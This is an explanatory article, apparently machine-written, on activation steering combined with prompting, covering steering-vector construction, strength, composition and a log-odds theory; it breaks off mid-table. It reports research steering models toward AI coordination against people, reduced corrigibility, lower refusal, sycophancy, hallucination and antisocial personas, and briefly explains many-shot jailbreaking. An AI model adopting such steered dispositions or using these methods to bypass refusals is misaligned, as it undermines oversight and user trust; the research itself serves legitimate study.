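# Combining activation steering with prompting, and interference among several steering vectors

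## What are prompting and activation steering, and what does it mean to combine them?

A large language model is a program that continues text. People usually control it by prompting, which means writing an instruction, such as "answer cheerfully", ahead of the question. In activation steering, the operator leaves the text unchanged and adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs, to make a trait such as cheerfulness more likely in the output. Neither method retrains the model. An operator can combine the two methods, and can also add several lists at once, such as one for cheerfulness and one for brevity.

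Researchers study these combinations to learn whether steering adds control beyond what a good prompt gives, and whether several steering interventions keep their separate effects in one model. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so most experiments use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Most of the models used have about 2 to 13 billion parameters.

### How a prompt changes activations

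A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. A token's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers that represents it at that layer. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, the list has 1,600 entries.

Each layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the list as a running sum, called the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

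A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token to another, and the multi-layer perceptron works on each token separately. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, only attention moves information between tokens (*Sightline*, 2026), though some hybrid designs have other layers that also do so. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream as running upwards through the layers and attention as running sideways across the text.

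In the prompt "Answer cheerfully. How was the match?", the word "cheerfully" alters the activations of later tokens, including those of the answer as the model writes it. This happens through attention heads, which are units that work in parallel within a layer. When the model processes the final token of the prompt, each head computes a query vector for that token and compares it with a key vector for every token so far, which gives each token a weight. The head then mixes the tokens' value vectors according to these weights and adds the result to the final token's residual stream. A prompt therefore acts on activations too, but indirectly, and by an amount that depends on the rest of the text.

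### How a steering vector is made and added

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that makes a chosen trait more likely when someone adds it to the activations. The usual recipe is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on examples with the trait and on examples without it, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

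The standard form of this recipe is Contrastive Activation Addition, introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). It averages over hundreds of pairs of prompts, which makes the vector less noisy than the earlier method in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which took the difference in activations between a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate". In more recent work, the model often writes the examples itself. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) instruct the model to show a trait or to avoid it, filter the responses with a second model, and average the activations over all response tokens. A vector made this way partly reflects how a prompt changed the activations, which is one reason to suspect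 that steering repeats what prompting does.

The steering rule is

h' = h + αv

where h is the activation, h' the steered activation and α, the coefficient, the number that sets the strength. Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation has three entries. The examples with the trait average (3, 1, 1) and those without it average (1, 2, 1), so v = (2, −1, 0). If the model meets a new text with h = (0.5, 1, 3) and α is 2, then h' = (0.5 + 4, 1 − 2, 3 + 0) = (4.5, −1, 3). The third entry, which did not differ between the two groups, stays as it was.

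How well steering works depends a good deal on where the researcher reads the activations used to build the vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering rule fixed and changed only the source text and the tokens read. Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the trait, before any answer, succeeded 48% of the time on average across three models. Vectors averaged over finished answers showing the trait succeeded 20% of the time. A weak steering result can therefore be due to the way the vector was built.

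Researchers must also choose the layer and token positions at which to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 Chat. The effects were largest somewhat before the middle of the model, around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. The researchers added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. Other experiments also steer the prompt's tokens, which changes the information later tokens receive through attention. Two studies that use the same vector and α may therefore apply different interventions.

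### Why too much strength damages the text

The coefficient α has no natural unit. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Persona Dosing* that the same value can produce different levels of a trait in different models, and different levels for different traits in one model. This is partly because a vector twice as long needs only half the α to have the same effect. Researchers therefore tune α for each vector, usually by raising it until the quality of the text starts to drop.

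The damage occurs because the model normalises the activation before each part of a layer does its computation, and again before the final conversion into probabilities. Normalising roughly means rescaling the list to a standard size. In the example above, h' = (4.5, −1, 3) has length 5.5, and rescaling it to length 1 gives about (0.82, −0.18, 0.55). The third entry, which carries information about the text, is still large. With α = 100, the steered activation is (200.5, −99, 3), and rescaling gives about (0.90, −0.44, 0.01), so almost none of the information about the text remains.

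*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as the steering strength α grows, a real transformer's next-token probabilities approach a limit that depends only on the vector, not on the prompt. A few tokens then have most of the probability. With a vector for "joy" at α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". With other vectors, the most likely token at some strengths was a punctuation mark.

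Their analysis also covers small values of α, where it measures damage by cross-entropy, the model's average surprise at ordinary text. Near α = 0, the increase in cross-entropy is proportional to α², so halving a small α cuts the increase to about a quarter. This relationship comes from a simplified model and holds only near zero, but in the eleven language models they tested, cross-entropy rose in a U-shape around zero and then leveled off at large strengths. Steering does some damage at any strength, but there is usually a range where the damage is small and the trait is already visible.

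### Adding several vectors

For several traits the simplest rule is additive composition, a plain sum:

h' = h + Σ αᵢvᵢ

Each vector vᵢ has its own coefficient αᵢ. If the second vector is (−1, 0, 2) and both coefficients are 1, adding it to the first vector, (2, −1, 0), gives (1, −1, 2). The push on the first entry shrinks from 2 to 1 because the two vectors have opposite signs there and partly cancel.

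This occurs with real vectors. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that, at one layer, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" have a cosine similarity of −0.45, and those for "casual" and "empathetic" have a cosine similarity of 0.46. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Adding the first pair can weaken both traits, while adding the second can push the activations too far in the direction the vectors share, causing the damage just described. The vectors also differ in length, and a long one can dominate the sum.

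### How researchers measure success

The most precise measure uses questions with fixed answers. The researcher asks, for example, "Is the following statement something you would say?" and measures the probability the model assigns to whichever answer, "Yes" or "No", matches the trait. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. It detects small changes without sampling text, but it cannot detect damage to the text because the model writes none.

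For free text, a second language model acts as judge, scoring trait expression, usually from 0 to 100, and, in a separate pass, coherence, meaning how fluent and sensible the answer is. Subbiah and colleagues and Jin and colleagues look for the strongest trait expression with an average coherence of at least 75. This minimum can determine how high a trait score is reached. With ordinary difference-in-means vectors on Qwen3-8B, Jin and colleagues reached a trait score of 89.9 for sycophancy while meeting it, but only 3.3 for "evil". Ye and colleagues are stricter about individual answers, counting each as a success only if it shows the trait and is readable.

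Perplexity measures fluency without a judge. A language model assigns a probability to each token of the steered text, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the text was about as hard to predict as an even choice among ten tokens. When Turner and colleagues steered Meta's OPT model away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 while perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8. The same method raised perplexity only from 6.3 to 6.7 on a Llama 3 model. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good text, because repetitive text is also easy to predict.

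### Log-odds and the possible outcomes

Probabilities are awkward for comparing combined effects, because they cannot exceed 1. A prompt that has already raised a probability to 0.90 leaves the vector only 0.10 to gain. Log-odds remove this ceiling. For a probability p they are

ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.73 has log-odds of about 1, and a probability of 0.88 has log-odds of about 2. Going from 0.50 to 0.73 adds 0.23 to the probability and going from 0.73 to 0.88 adds only 0.15, but both steps raise the log-odds by about 1. Bigelow and colleagues use log-odds in their theory of how the effects of prompts and steering vectors add up.

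An invented case shows what a combination can do. Without any intervention a model gives the trait-matching answer with probability 0.50. A prompt alone raises this to 0.73, and so does a vector alone, so that each adds 1 in log-odds. Together they might give any of the following:

| Outcome | Probability with both | Log-odds with both | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.88 | 2 | The separate effects sum |
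| Redundant | 0.73 | 1 | The vector adds nothing to the prompt |
| Interfering | 0.62 | 0.5 | Both together do worse than either alone |
| More than additive | 0.95 | 3 | Each strengthens the other |

A result between 0.73 and 0.88 would be partly redundant. "Interference" can also mean any departure from the sum, and in that sense every row except the additive one shows interference.

When two vectors steer different traits, each trait needs its own score. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) compares each trait's score under joint steering with its best score under its own vector. The paper calls a pair constructive if both traits still score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points, dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20, and destructive if both lose more than 20. These categories overlap, so a pair whose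 scores fall from 90 to 60 and from 90 to 40 is both dominant and destructive. The paper sets no test for gains above the separate scores, so a more-than-additive pair would count as constructive.

Whether a prompt and a steering vector appear to combine additively can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a prompt raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.90, a vector alone raises it from 0.50 to 0.68, and the two together raise it to 0.95. In probability, the vector adds 0.18 by itself but only 0.05 on top of the prompt, so a reader would probably call it redundant. In log-odds, the vector adds about 0.75 both by itself and on top of the prompt (from 2.20 to 2.94), so the combination is additive.

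The disagreement can also go the other way. *PERSONA* (2026) added a vector for "inventive" to one for "nervous" and measured the side effect on a third trait, carelessness. The baseline score was 2.8. Separately, the vectors raised it by 0.7 and 7.7 points, and together they raised it to 11.2, which is exactly additive in points. If we treat these scores as percentages, which is a loose reading of a judge's ratings, adding the effects in log-odds predicts about 12.9, so the measured 11.2 is slightly less than additive on that scale.

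For this reason, log-odds suit answer probabilities better than judge scores, but they still need care when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the log-odds by about 0.7, nearly as much as going from 0.90 to 0.95, and an error of one percentage point is easy to make with 50 test questions.

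## Does a steering vector add control beyond a good prompt?

A steering vector adds control if a prompt plus the vector does better than the same prompt alone. Many studies instead compare a vector alone with a prompt alone. This shows which method works better, but not whether using both helps. A vector that does worse than a prompt may still improve results when combined with it. If the prompt is poorly worded, though, the vector may add only what better wording would have achieved.

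### Prompts and vectors used separately

The common view that prompting works better rests largely on *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can bring a named concept into a model's answers. Prompting beat steering there, and steering with sparse autoencoders did especially badly. These networks break activations down into many features, each with a direction that can serve as a steering vector.

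Later work has narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, which then came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to produce a vector from a written instruction, and its best version approaches prompting on instructions from its training data. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) learns how strongly to steer each token by imitating the effect of a prompt. It compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personas, but prompting stays ahead on IFEval, which tests requests that a program can check, such as "answer in JSON". *One Token Can Be Enough* (October 2026) still describes prompting as a strong baseline that can offer a better trade-off between control and text quality, particularly for inserting a concept.

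The kind of trait also matters. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. In four of their five categories the average trait scores, out of 100, were:

| Category | Vector alone | Prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours (deception, sycophancy and so on) | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes (pirate, vegan advocate and so on) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
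| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. To answer as Marie Curie, a model needs facts about her life, and a prompt that names her lets it retrieve them. This is plausible, but they steered at a single layer and built each vector from only ten prompts, each paired with 20 questions. A better vector might do better on public figures.

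Steering had small leads for personality and misalignment, but its answers were much less coherent and relevant. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for prompted GPT-4.1. These averages cover all trials, and since Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20, the strongest settings may account for much of the loss. Even so, a lead of two or three points in trait expression is not much of an advantage if the answers often miss the question. The prompt was also simple, consisting of "You are" plus a description.

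Steering had a much larger lead on a few individual behaviours. For hallucination (inventing facts), it scored over 60 points higher than prompting. Developers train chat models not to make things up, so prompting them to do so may have little effect. Steering may therefore be most useful for behaviours that models are trained to avoid.

### System prompts with a vector added

Panickssery and colleagues tested prompting and steering together in 2023 on Llama 2 13B Chat. For each of seven behaviours, they wrote two system prompts (instructions that come before the user's first message), one asking for the behaviour and one asking for its opposite. With each prompt, they added the steering vector (α = 1), left it out (α = 0) or subtracted it (α = −1). Each score is the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour, over 50 two-choice questions not used to build the vector.

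| Behaviour | No prompt, 0 | No prompt, +1 | No prompt, −1 | Prompt for, 0 | Prompt for, +1 | Prompt for, −1 | Prompt against, 0 | Prompt against, +1 | Prompt against, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
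| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

AI coordination means siding with other AI systems over people, corrigibility means accepting correction, and myopic reward means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The label "survival instinct" is misleading because a high score appears to mean that the model accepts shutdown. The prompt "for" this behavior, which tells the model that it is happy to be turned off, raises the score.

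Adding the vector to a prompt for the behaviour raised the score in five of seven cases. Corrigibility, for example, rose from 0.79 to 0.93, and the vector's effect in log-odds was nearly the same as without a prompt. The score fell for sycophancy (0.67 to 0.63) and refusal (0.95 to 0.92). The sycophancy vector also lowered the score without a prompt, so the drop was probably caused by the vector itself rather than by combining it with a prompt. The refusal vector raised the score from 0.78 to 0.86 without a prompt, so refusal is the only behaviour where the prompt and the vector may have interfered, but a drop of 0.03 on 50 questions may also be noise.

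The gains were smaller in the other direction. Subtracting the vector under a prompt against the behaviour lowered six of the seven scores, but only corrigibility (0.53 to 0.32) and refusal (0.74 to 0.41) fell by more than 0.05. Adding the vector under the same prompt, so that the two opposed each other, still raised six of the seven scores.

The prompts were weak. Each was a single sentence, such as "You are myopic and only care about immediate short-term reward." The hallucination prompt didn't raise the score (0.54 to 0.52), so the rise to 0.87 with the vector is poor evidence that a vector adds to a good prompt. Corrigibility, myopic reward and survival instinct are fairer tests because the prompt alone raised their scores by 0.17 to 0.32. Adding the vector raised them by a further 0.13 to 0.26.

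Panickssery and colleagues also gave the vectors more data, building each one from 290 to 1,000 pairs of questions in the same two-choice format as the test, while the prompt contained no examples. They tried several system prompts and concede that better ones might achieve more, but they count it in favour of steering that it needs no manual search for wording. The combined test put the vectors at a slight disadvantage by using layer 13, just below the layers that usually work best in this model.

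A few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples ahead of the question, makes the comparison more even. In a blog post on the same project, Turner, a co-author, compared sycophantic, neutral and anti-sycophantic few-shot prompts, and plotted the probability of the sycophantic answer against the vector's strength. The lines were mostly shifted copies of one another, so the vector had about the same effect whichever prompt came before it. With the 7-billion-parameter model, however, the sycophantic examples had almost no effect, so the vector was again compared with a weak prompt. Panickssery and colleagues report that few-shot prompts also had less effect than system prompts in their early trials.

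The sycophancy vector worked well in Turner's test, but adding it lowered the sycophancy score in the table above. The two tests used different questions and prompts, so results for the same behaviour can change with the set-up.

### Instructions that a program can check

Requests about format, length or wording avoid some of these problems, because the prompt can state exactly what the user wants and a program can check the answer. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used such requests from IFEval with Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. Their vector for "answer in JSON" is the difference between the mean last-token activations for queries with and without that instruction. They tested the vector both with the instruction in the prompt and without it.

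For format instructions, they set the strength separately at each token:

α = m − h·u

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, h·u measures how far the current activation lies in that direction, and m is the average h·u over prompts that contain the instruction. Suppose m is 10. The rule gives α = 8 if the prompt doesn't mention JSON and h·u is 2, but only α = 1 if the prompt asks for JSON and h·u is already 9. Steering therefore adds only what the prompt leaves missing, which reduces the risk of over-steering but also limits how much the vector can add to a prompt that works.

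In tests by Stolfo and colleagues, models given no written instruction met the required format by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, accuracy was already between 60% and 90%. Steering produced a noticeable further gain in two of the four models, and only the gain for Phi-3 was statistically significant. The researchers also switched steering off for any instruction where it had not helped on separate validation prompts, so the test excluded many cases where a vector might have done harm.

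For these tasks, the written instruction alone worked far better than the vector alone. A vector can lose details that vary between requests. For example, one instruction asks the model to end with a particular sentence, which differs from prompt to prompt. Steering worked poorly for this instruction, probably because averaging over many prompts removes the sentence.

Length is easier to steer because it varies by degree. Stolfo and colleagues made a vector from requests for brief answers and applied it to Phi-3 without any length instruction. As α rose from 0 to 40, a movie plot shrank from 324 words to 23. They then added an explicit limit of one to five sentences to 200 prompts and applied the same vector with α = 20. Compliance rose significantly at all five limits, a gain over the clear instruction alone. But the limits were maximums, so anything that shortened the answer would help,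 and a prompt that also said "be brief" might have closed part of the gap.

Word bans give a better reason to think that a vector can do what a prompt can't. A prompt that bans a word has to contain it, as in "do not use the word step". Stolfo and colleagues found that a vector computed from such bans made the banned word more likely, so they computed a vector for using the word and subtracted it. This significantly reduced unwanted words in both models they tested when the prompt contained no ban. When the prompt did contain a ban, the further reduction was significant for Gemma 2 2B but not for Phi-3. None of the gains was significant when the task was to get a model to include a word.

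Steering reduced answer quality modestly. For each query, GPT-4o wrote five yes/no questions about what a good answer should contain, then scored the answers against them. When the prompt already contained the instruction, steering lowered the score only slightly, except in Gemma 2 2B. Without the instruction, steering lowered it somewhat more, about as much as adding the instruction to the prompt would have. In a few cases the steered model repeated itself or produced nonsense.

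This study used clear, direct prompts, so its results are harder to dismiss than those of the tests with one-sentence personas. But its models were small and failed to follow 10% to 40% of the format instructions. A vector could add much less to a model that follows such instructions nearly every time.

### Tuned vectors and fixed prompts

Two studies from 2026 report larger gains from combining the methods. In both, the researchers searched for the best steering strength but kept the prompt fixed.

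Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered 14 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters towards and away from five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The prompts came from Personality Prompting, an established method for this purpose, so they were probably better than a hand-written sentence. The vectors were differences in means from 1,000 short first-person statements, half expressing the trait and half its opposite. Blas and colleagues scaled each vector so that α = 1 covers half the distance between the two group averages. They then raised α in whole steps at every layer until the text lost fluency, and kept the strongest setting. GPT-5.1 rated the answers to open questions, and the ratings combine into a score with a maximum of 10.

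The vector alone beat the prompt alone in 11 models. Size did not decide the matter:

| Model | Prompt alone | Vector alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.7 | 9.2 |

Combining a prompt with a steering vector beat either method alone in 13 of the 14 models, including those of around 30 billion parameters. The improvement was 5.6% to 21.9% over the prompt and 3.3% to 26.7% over the vector. Blas and colleagues left out of this comparison the fourteenth model, Gemma 3 1B, which had yielded only one valid steering result.

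This is the strongest evidence that a vector can add to a competent prompt, but the comparison favours the vector. Blas and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for each model, trait and direction, using the same type of question as in the final test, but did no such search for the prompt. However, they combined the prompt with the strength that had worked best for the vector alone, so the combination might improve further if tuned separately. The answers were also at most 64 tokens long, too short to show whether a steered model drifts or starts repeating itself over several paragraphs.

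An earlier study by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, including Blas, found that the same kind of prompt beat difference-in-means vectors on these traits. Blas and colleagues attribute the reversal to their wider search over steering strengths. If they are right, a wider search over prompts might reverse the result again.

Steering also gave them finer control over how strongly a trait appeared. Trait scores rose or fell roughly linearly between α = 0 and the best setting, and a linear fit explained at least 85% of the variation in 89% of the 130 cases. They could also switch vectors partway through an answer, which made an essay on *Finding Nemo* turn sadistic in the middle and then change again. Their claim that prompting cannot do this seems too strong, since a prompt can ask in advance for a change of tone. But a vector lets the operator choose the token at which the change begins.

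In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to make a model hold the average values of people in Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam, rather than produce the strongest possible effect. They took these averages from the World Values Survey, which places countries on a map with two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. The researchers wrote everyday dilemmas with two options, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They used the model's probabilities for the two options to calculate its position on the map and its distance from the real country.

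They used a short prompt ("You are a person born in" a given country) and a detailed one that listed typical survey answers. They then combined prompts and vectors in two ways. In one set-up they built the vector from dilemmas that mention no country, and added it to the prompted model. In the other they built the vector while the country prompt was already in place. These are the distances for two of the four countries, where lower is better:

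| Model and country | No intervention | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Prompt + neutral vector | Prompt + vector built under the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, India | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Vietnam | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.53 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B, India | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Vietnam | 3.05 | 2.95 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 0.96 |
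| Qwen3 4B, India | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 4B, Vietnam | 2.97 | 2.78 | 2.87 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Qwen gained the most from combining the two methods. Averaged over all four countries, it was 2.70 from the target with the detailed prompt and 0.50 away with the prompt plus neutral vector. The combination changed both the direction and the size of Qwen's movement across the map. The prompt mainly moved Gemma further along the path it already took with the vector. Llama changed direction but moved only a short way under any method. The two ways of building the vector gave similar positions for Llama and Gemma, but the choice between them affected Qwen's path more.

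As in the personality study, Dang and colleagues tuned only the vector. For each model and country, they chose the α that minimised the distance to that country's survey position, which is also the measure of success. Their search included α = 0, which is the prompt alone, so the combination could never do worse than the prompt on the tuning questions. On new questions, it sometimes did worse. For Gemma on Denmark, the distance was 1.19 with the detailed prompt alone, and 1.63 and 2.09 with the two combinations. The reported significance tests compare each method with the untouched model, so they don't test whether a vector improves on the prompt. For Qwen on Vietnam, the gap between the prompt and the combination is wide enough to leave little doubt, but for Llama on India their confidence intervals overlap.

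The detailed prompts are also awkwardly worded ("You have Might sign a petition"), and some of their content looks wrong. The Danish persona is "Not very happy" and the Mexican one is "Not at all happy", although people in both countries usually report high levels of happiness. A reversed answer scale would produce this pattern. Happiness is one of the ten survey items behind the map, so such an error could push the prompted model away from its target. Part of the vector's advantage may therefore come from correcting this error, since the vector is fitted to the real position.

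Adding the neutral vector to the detailed prompt caused a small drop in general knowledge. Accuracy on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam-style test, fell by about two to three percentage points in each model. The prompt alone had already lowered Gemma's accuracy by nearly five points.

### Coupled values

An operator may want to change one value and leave another alone. Dang and colleagues found that neither method managed this well. When they steered along one axis of the cultural map, the model also moved along the other. They measure this coupling, which they call latent entanglement, as

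E = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|

E is 0 if only the intended value changes and 1 if both values change equally. With the vector alone, E was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. When Gemma moved one unit on the intended axis, it moved about three-quarters of a unit on the other. The coupling reportedly also persisted under prompting. A prompt plus a neutral vector lowered E to 0.53 in Llama, but only to 0.73 in Gemma and 0.74 in Qwen. In workplace dilemmas, E didn't fall in any of the three models.

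Some coupling between the two axes may be accurate, because they have a correlation of 0.47 across the countries in the survey and a model that has learned how human values go together should reflect that. The vectors of Blas and colleagues also moved personality traits other than the intended one, but the pattern matched a standard model of human personality in only 46% of the cases they could check. Correlations among human traits therefore explain only part of the side effects.

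Coupling matters most when the target combines values that the model doesn't readily produce together. With the prompt plus neutral vector, Gemma closed 22% to 54% of the gap to Denmark on the traditional to secular-rational axis across family, legal and workplace dilemmas. On the survival to self-expression axis, it moved away from Denmark in all three types of dilemma, by 17% to 40% of the original gap.

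## Why would the effects of a prompt and a vector add up?

In most of the experiments above, a vector still changed a model's behaviour after a prompt had changed it. Bigelow and colleagues (ICML 2026) offer an explanation that also predicts the size of the combined effect. In their theory, prompts and steering vectors both change the probability that a model assigns to a hidden concept, such as "the speaker is a cheerful person", and the two changes add when measured in log-odds. They call this probability a belief, a technical term that doesn't imply the model has opinions.

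### Examples as evidence

The theory deals with prompts that consist of examples. It starts from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. In log-odds the rule is a sum:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + ln(P(evidence | concept) / P(evidence | no concept))

The log-odds before the evidence are the prior. The last term is positive if the evidence is more likely when the concept applies than when it doesn't.

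Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −4 for some persona, which is a probability of 0.018. The prompt then gives a question and an answer that someone with the persona is 2.7 times as likely to give as someone without it. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the log-odds rise to −3 and the probability to 0.05. A second, independent example of the same kind raises the log-odds to −2 and the probability to 0.12.

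By this reasoning, N examples should add N times as much as one. Real models gain less from each further example. Bigelow and colleagues therefore add a discount, based on earlier findings that a model's surprise at the nth example falls roughly as a power of n. If the surprise falls as A/nᵈ, its sum over N examples is approximately

A·N^(1−d) / (1−d)

They combine the constants into one number, γ, so that the evidence from N examples is γN^(1−d). The exponent d, which the paper writes as α, sets how quickly the evidence added by each further example shrinks. If d is 0, every example counts in full. If d is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so 4 examples add 2γ and 16 add 4γ. This discount describes how language models actually respond. It doesn't come from Bayes' rule, which would count independent examples in full.

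### A vector as a change in the prior

For steering, Bigelow and colleagues rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. They assume that the directions for different concepts are nearly at right angles, and that the log-odds of a concept are a linear function of the activation h:

log-odds = w·h + k

Here w is a fixed list of weights, k is a constant, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results. If an operator adds αv to the activation, the log-odds become

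w·(h + αv) + k = w·h + k + α(w·v)

The prompt changes only h, and the vector adds α(w·v) to the log-odds whatever h is. For example, if w·v is 0.5 and α is 2, the vector adds 1 whether the prompt alone puts the log-odds at −3 or 2.

Bigelow and colleagues treat this shift as a change in the prior because it is the same for every text. That label is partly a matter of interpretation, since a vector that acted as one extra piece of evidence, identical in every context, would produce the same numbers. Experiments can test whether the effects add, but we can't tell from additivity alone which description is right.

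A similar result follows from the simplified language model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues use to study steering strength, and their analysis doesn't involve beliefs at all. In that model, steering with a difference in means changes the log-odds of one token over another by

α(M₁ − M₂)

where M₁ and M₂ measure how much more likely each token is after texts with the trait than after texts without it, as an average difference in log-probability. The change doesn't depend on the prompt. Additivity is exact here because the simplified model converts the activation into token scores in a single linear step. In a real transformer steered at a middle layer, the activation still has to pass through many non-linear layers, so additivity there is a hypothesis that needs testing.

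### The formula and the crossover

Putting the two parts together gives the formula of Bigelow and colleagues:

log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−d)

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no vector, and a is the amount that one unit of α adds.

The crossover, N*, is the number of examples at which the model becomes as likely to give the persona's answer as not. The probability is then 0.5 and the log-odds are 0, so γN^(1−d) must equal −(aα + b). Solving for N gives

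N* = [−(aα + b) / γ]^(1/(1−d))

In a made-up example with b = −4, a = γ = 1 and d = 0.5, this becomes N* = (4 − α)². The model needs 16 examples without a vector, 9 if α is 1 and 4 if α is 2. Subtracting the vector (α = −1) raises the number to 25. If aα + b is above 0, the model favours the persona without any examples and there is no crossover.

The number of examples a vector can replace depends heavily on the discount d. If d is 0.75 and the other constants stay the same, N* is (4 − α)⁴, or 256, 81 and 16 for α = 0, 1 and 2. The first unit of α then replaces 175 examples instead of 7.

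### Why behaviour can change suddenly

In the invented case with d = 0.5, the probabilities of the persona's answer are:

| Examples in the prompt | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Each unit of α adds 1 to the log-odds in every row. But increasing α from 0 to 2 raises the probability by 0.10 with no examples, 0.46 with nine and 0.10 with 36. So a vector that seems nearly useless alone can make a large difference to a prompt that almost works, and will look redundant when added to a prompt that already works well.

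The same arithmetic explains sudden changes in behaviour without requiring anything inside the model to switch on at the crossover. Adding examples or raising α has little visible effect while the log-odds are far below 0, but changes the probability quickly near the crossover. The change is more abrupt when a is larger. With a = 8, moving α from 0.25 below the crossover to 0.25 above it takes the log-odds from −2 to 2 and the probability from 0.12 to 0.88.

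This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour until the model imitates them. A model might pass safety tests with short prompts and fail with somewhat longer ones. Bigelow and colleagues suggest their formula could help developers predict where this change will occur.

### How well the formula predicts behaviour

To test the theory, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about personas that chat models normally reject: three antisocial personality types and two bleak outlooks on life. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the questions, so a model could not do well by always answering "Yes".

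They steered each model at its most effective layer. For each combination of strength and number of examples, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples. This gave 725 averages for each model and persona, to which they fitted the four constants a, b, γ and d. To check the predictions, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the results they had left out. The correlations between predicted and measured values were:

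| Model and task | All held-out results | Crossovers |
|---|---|---|
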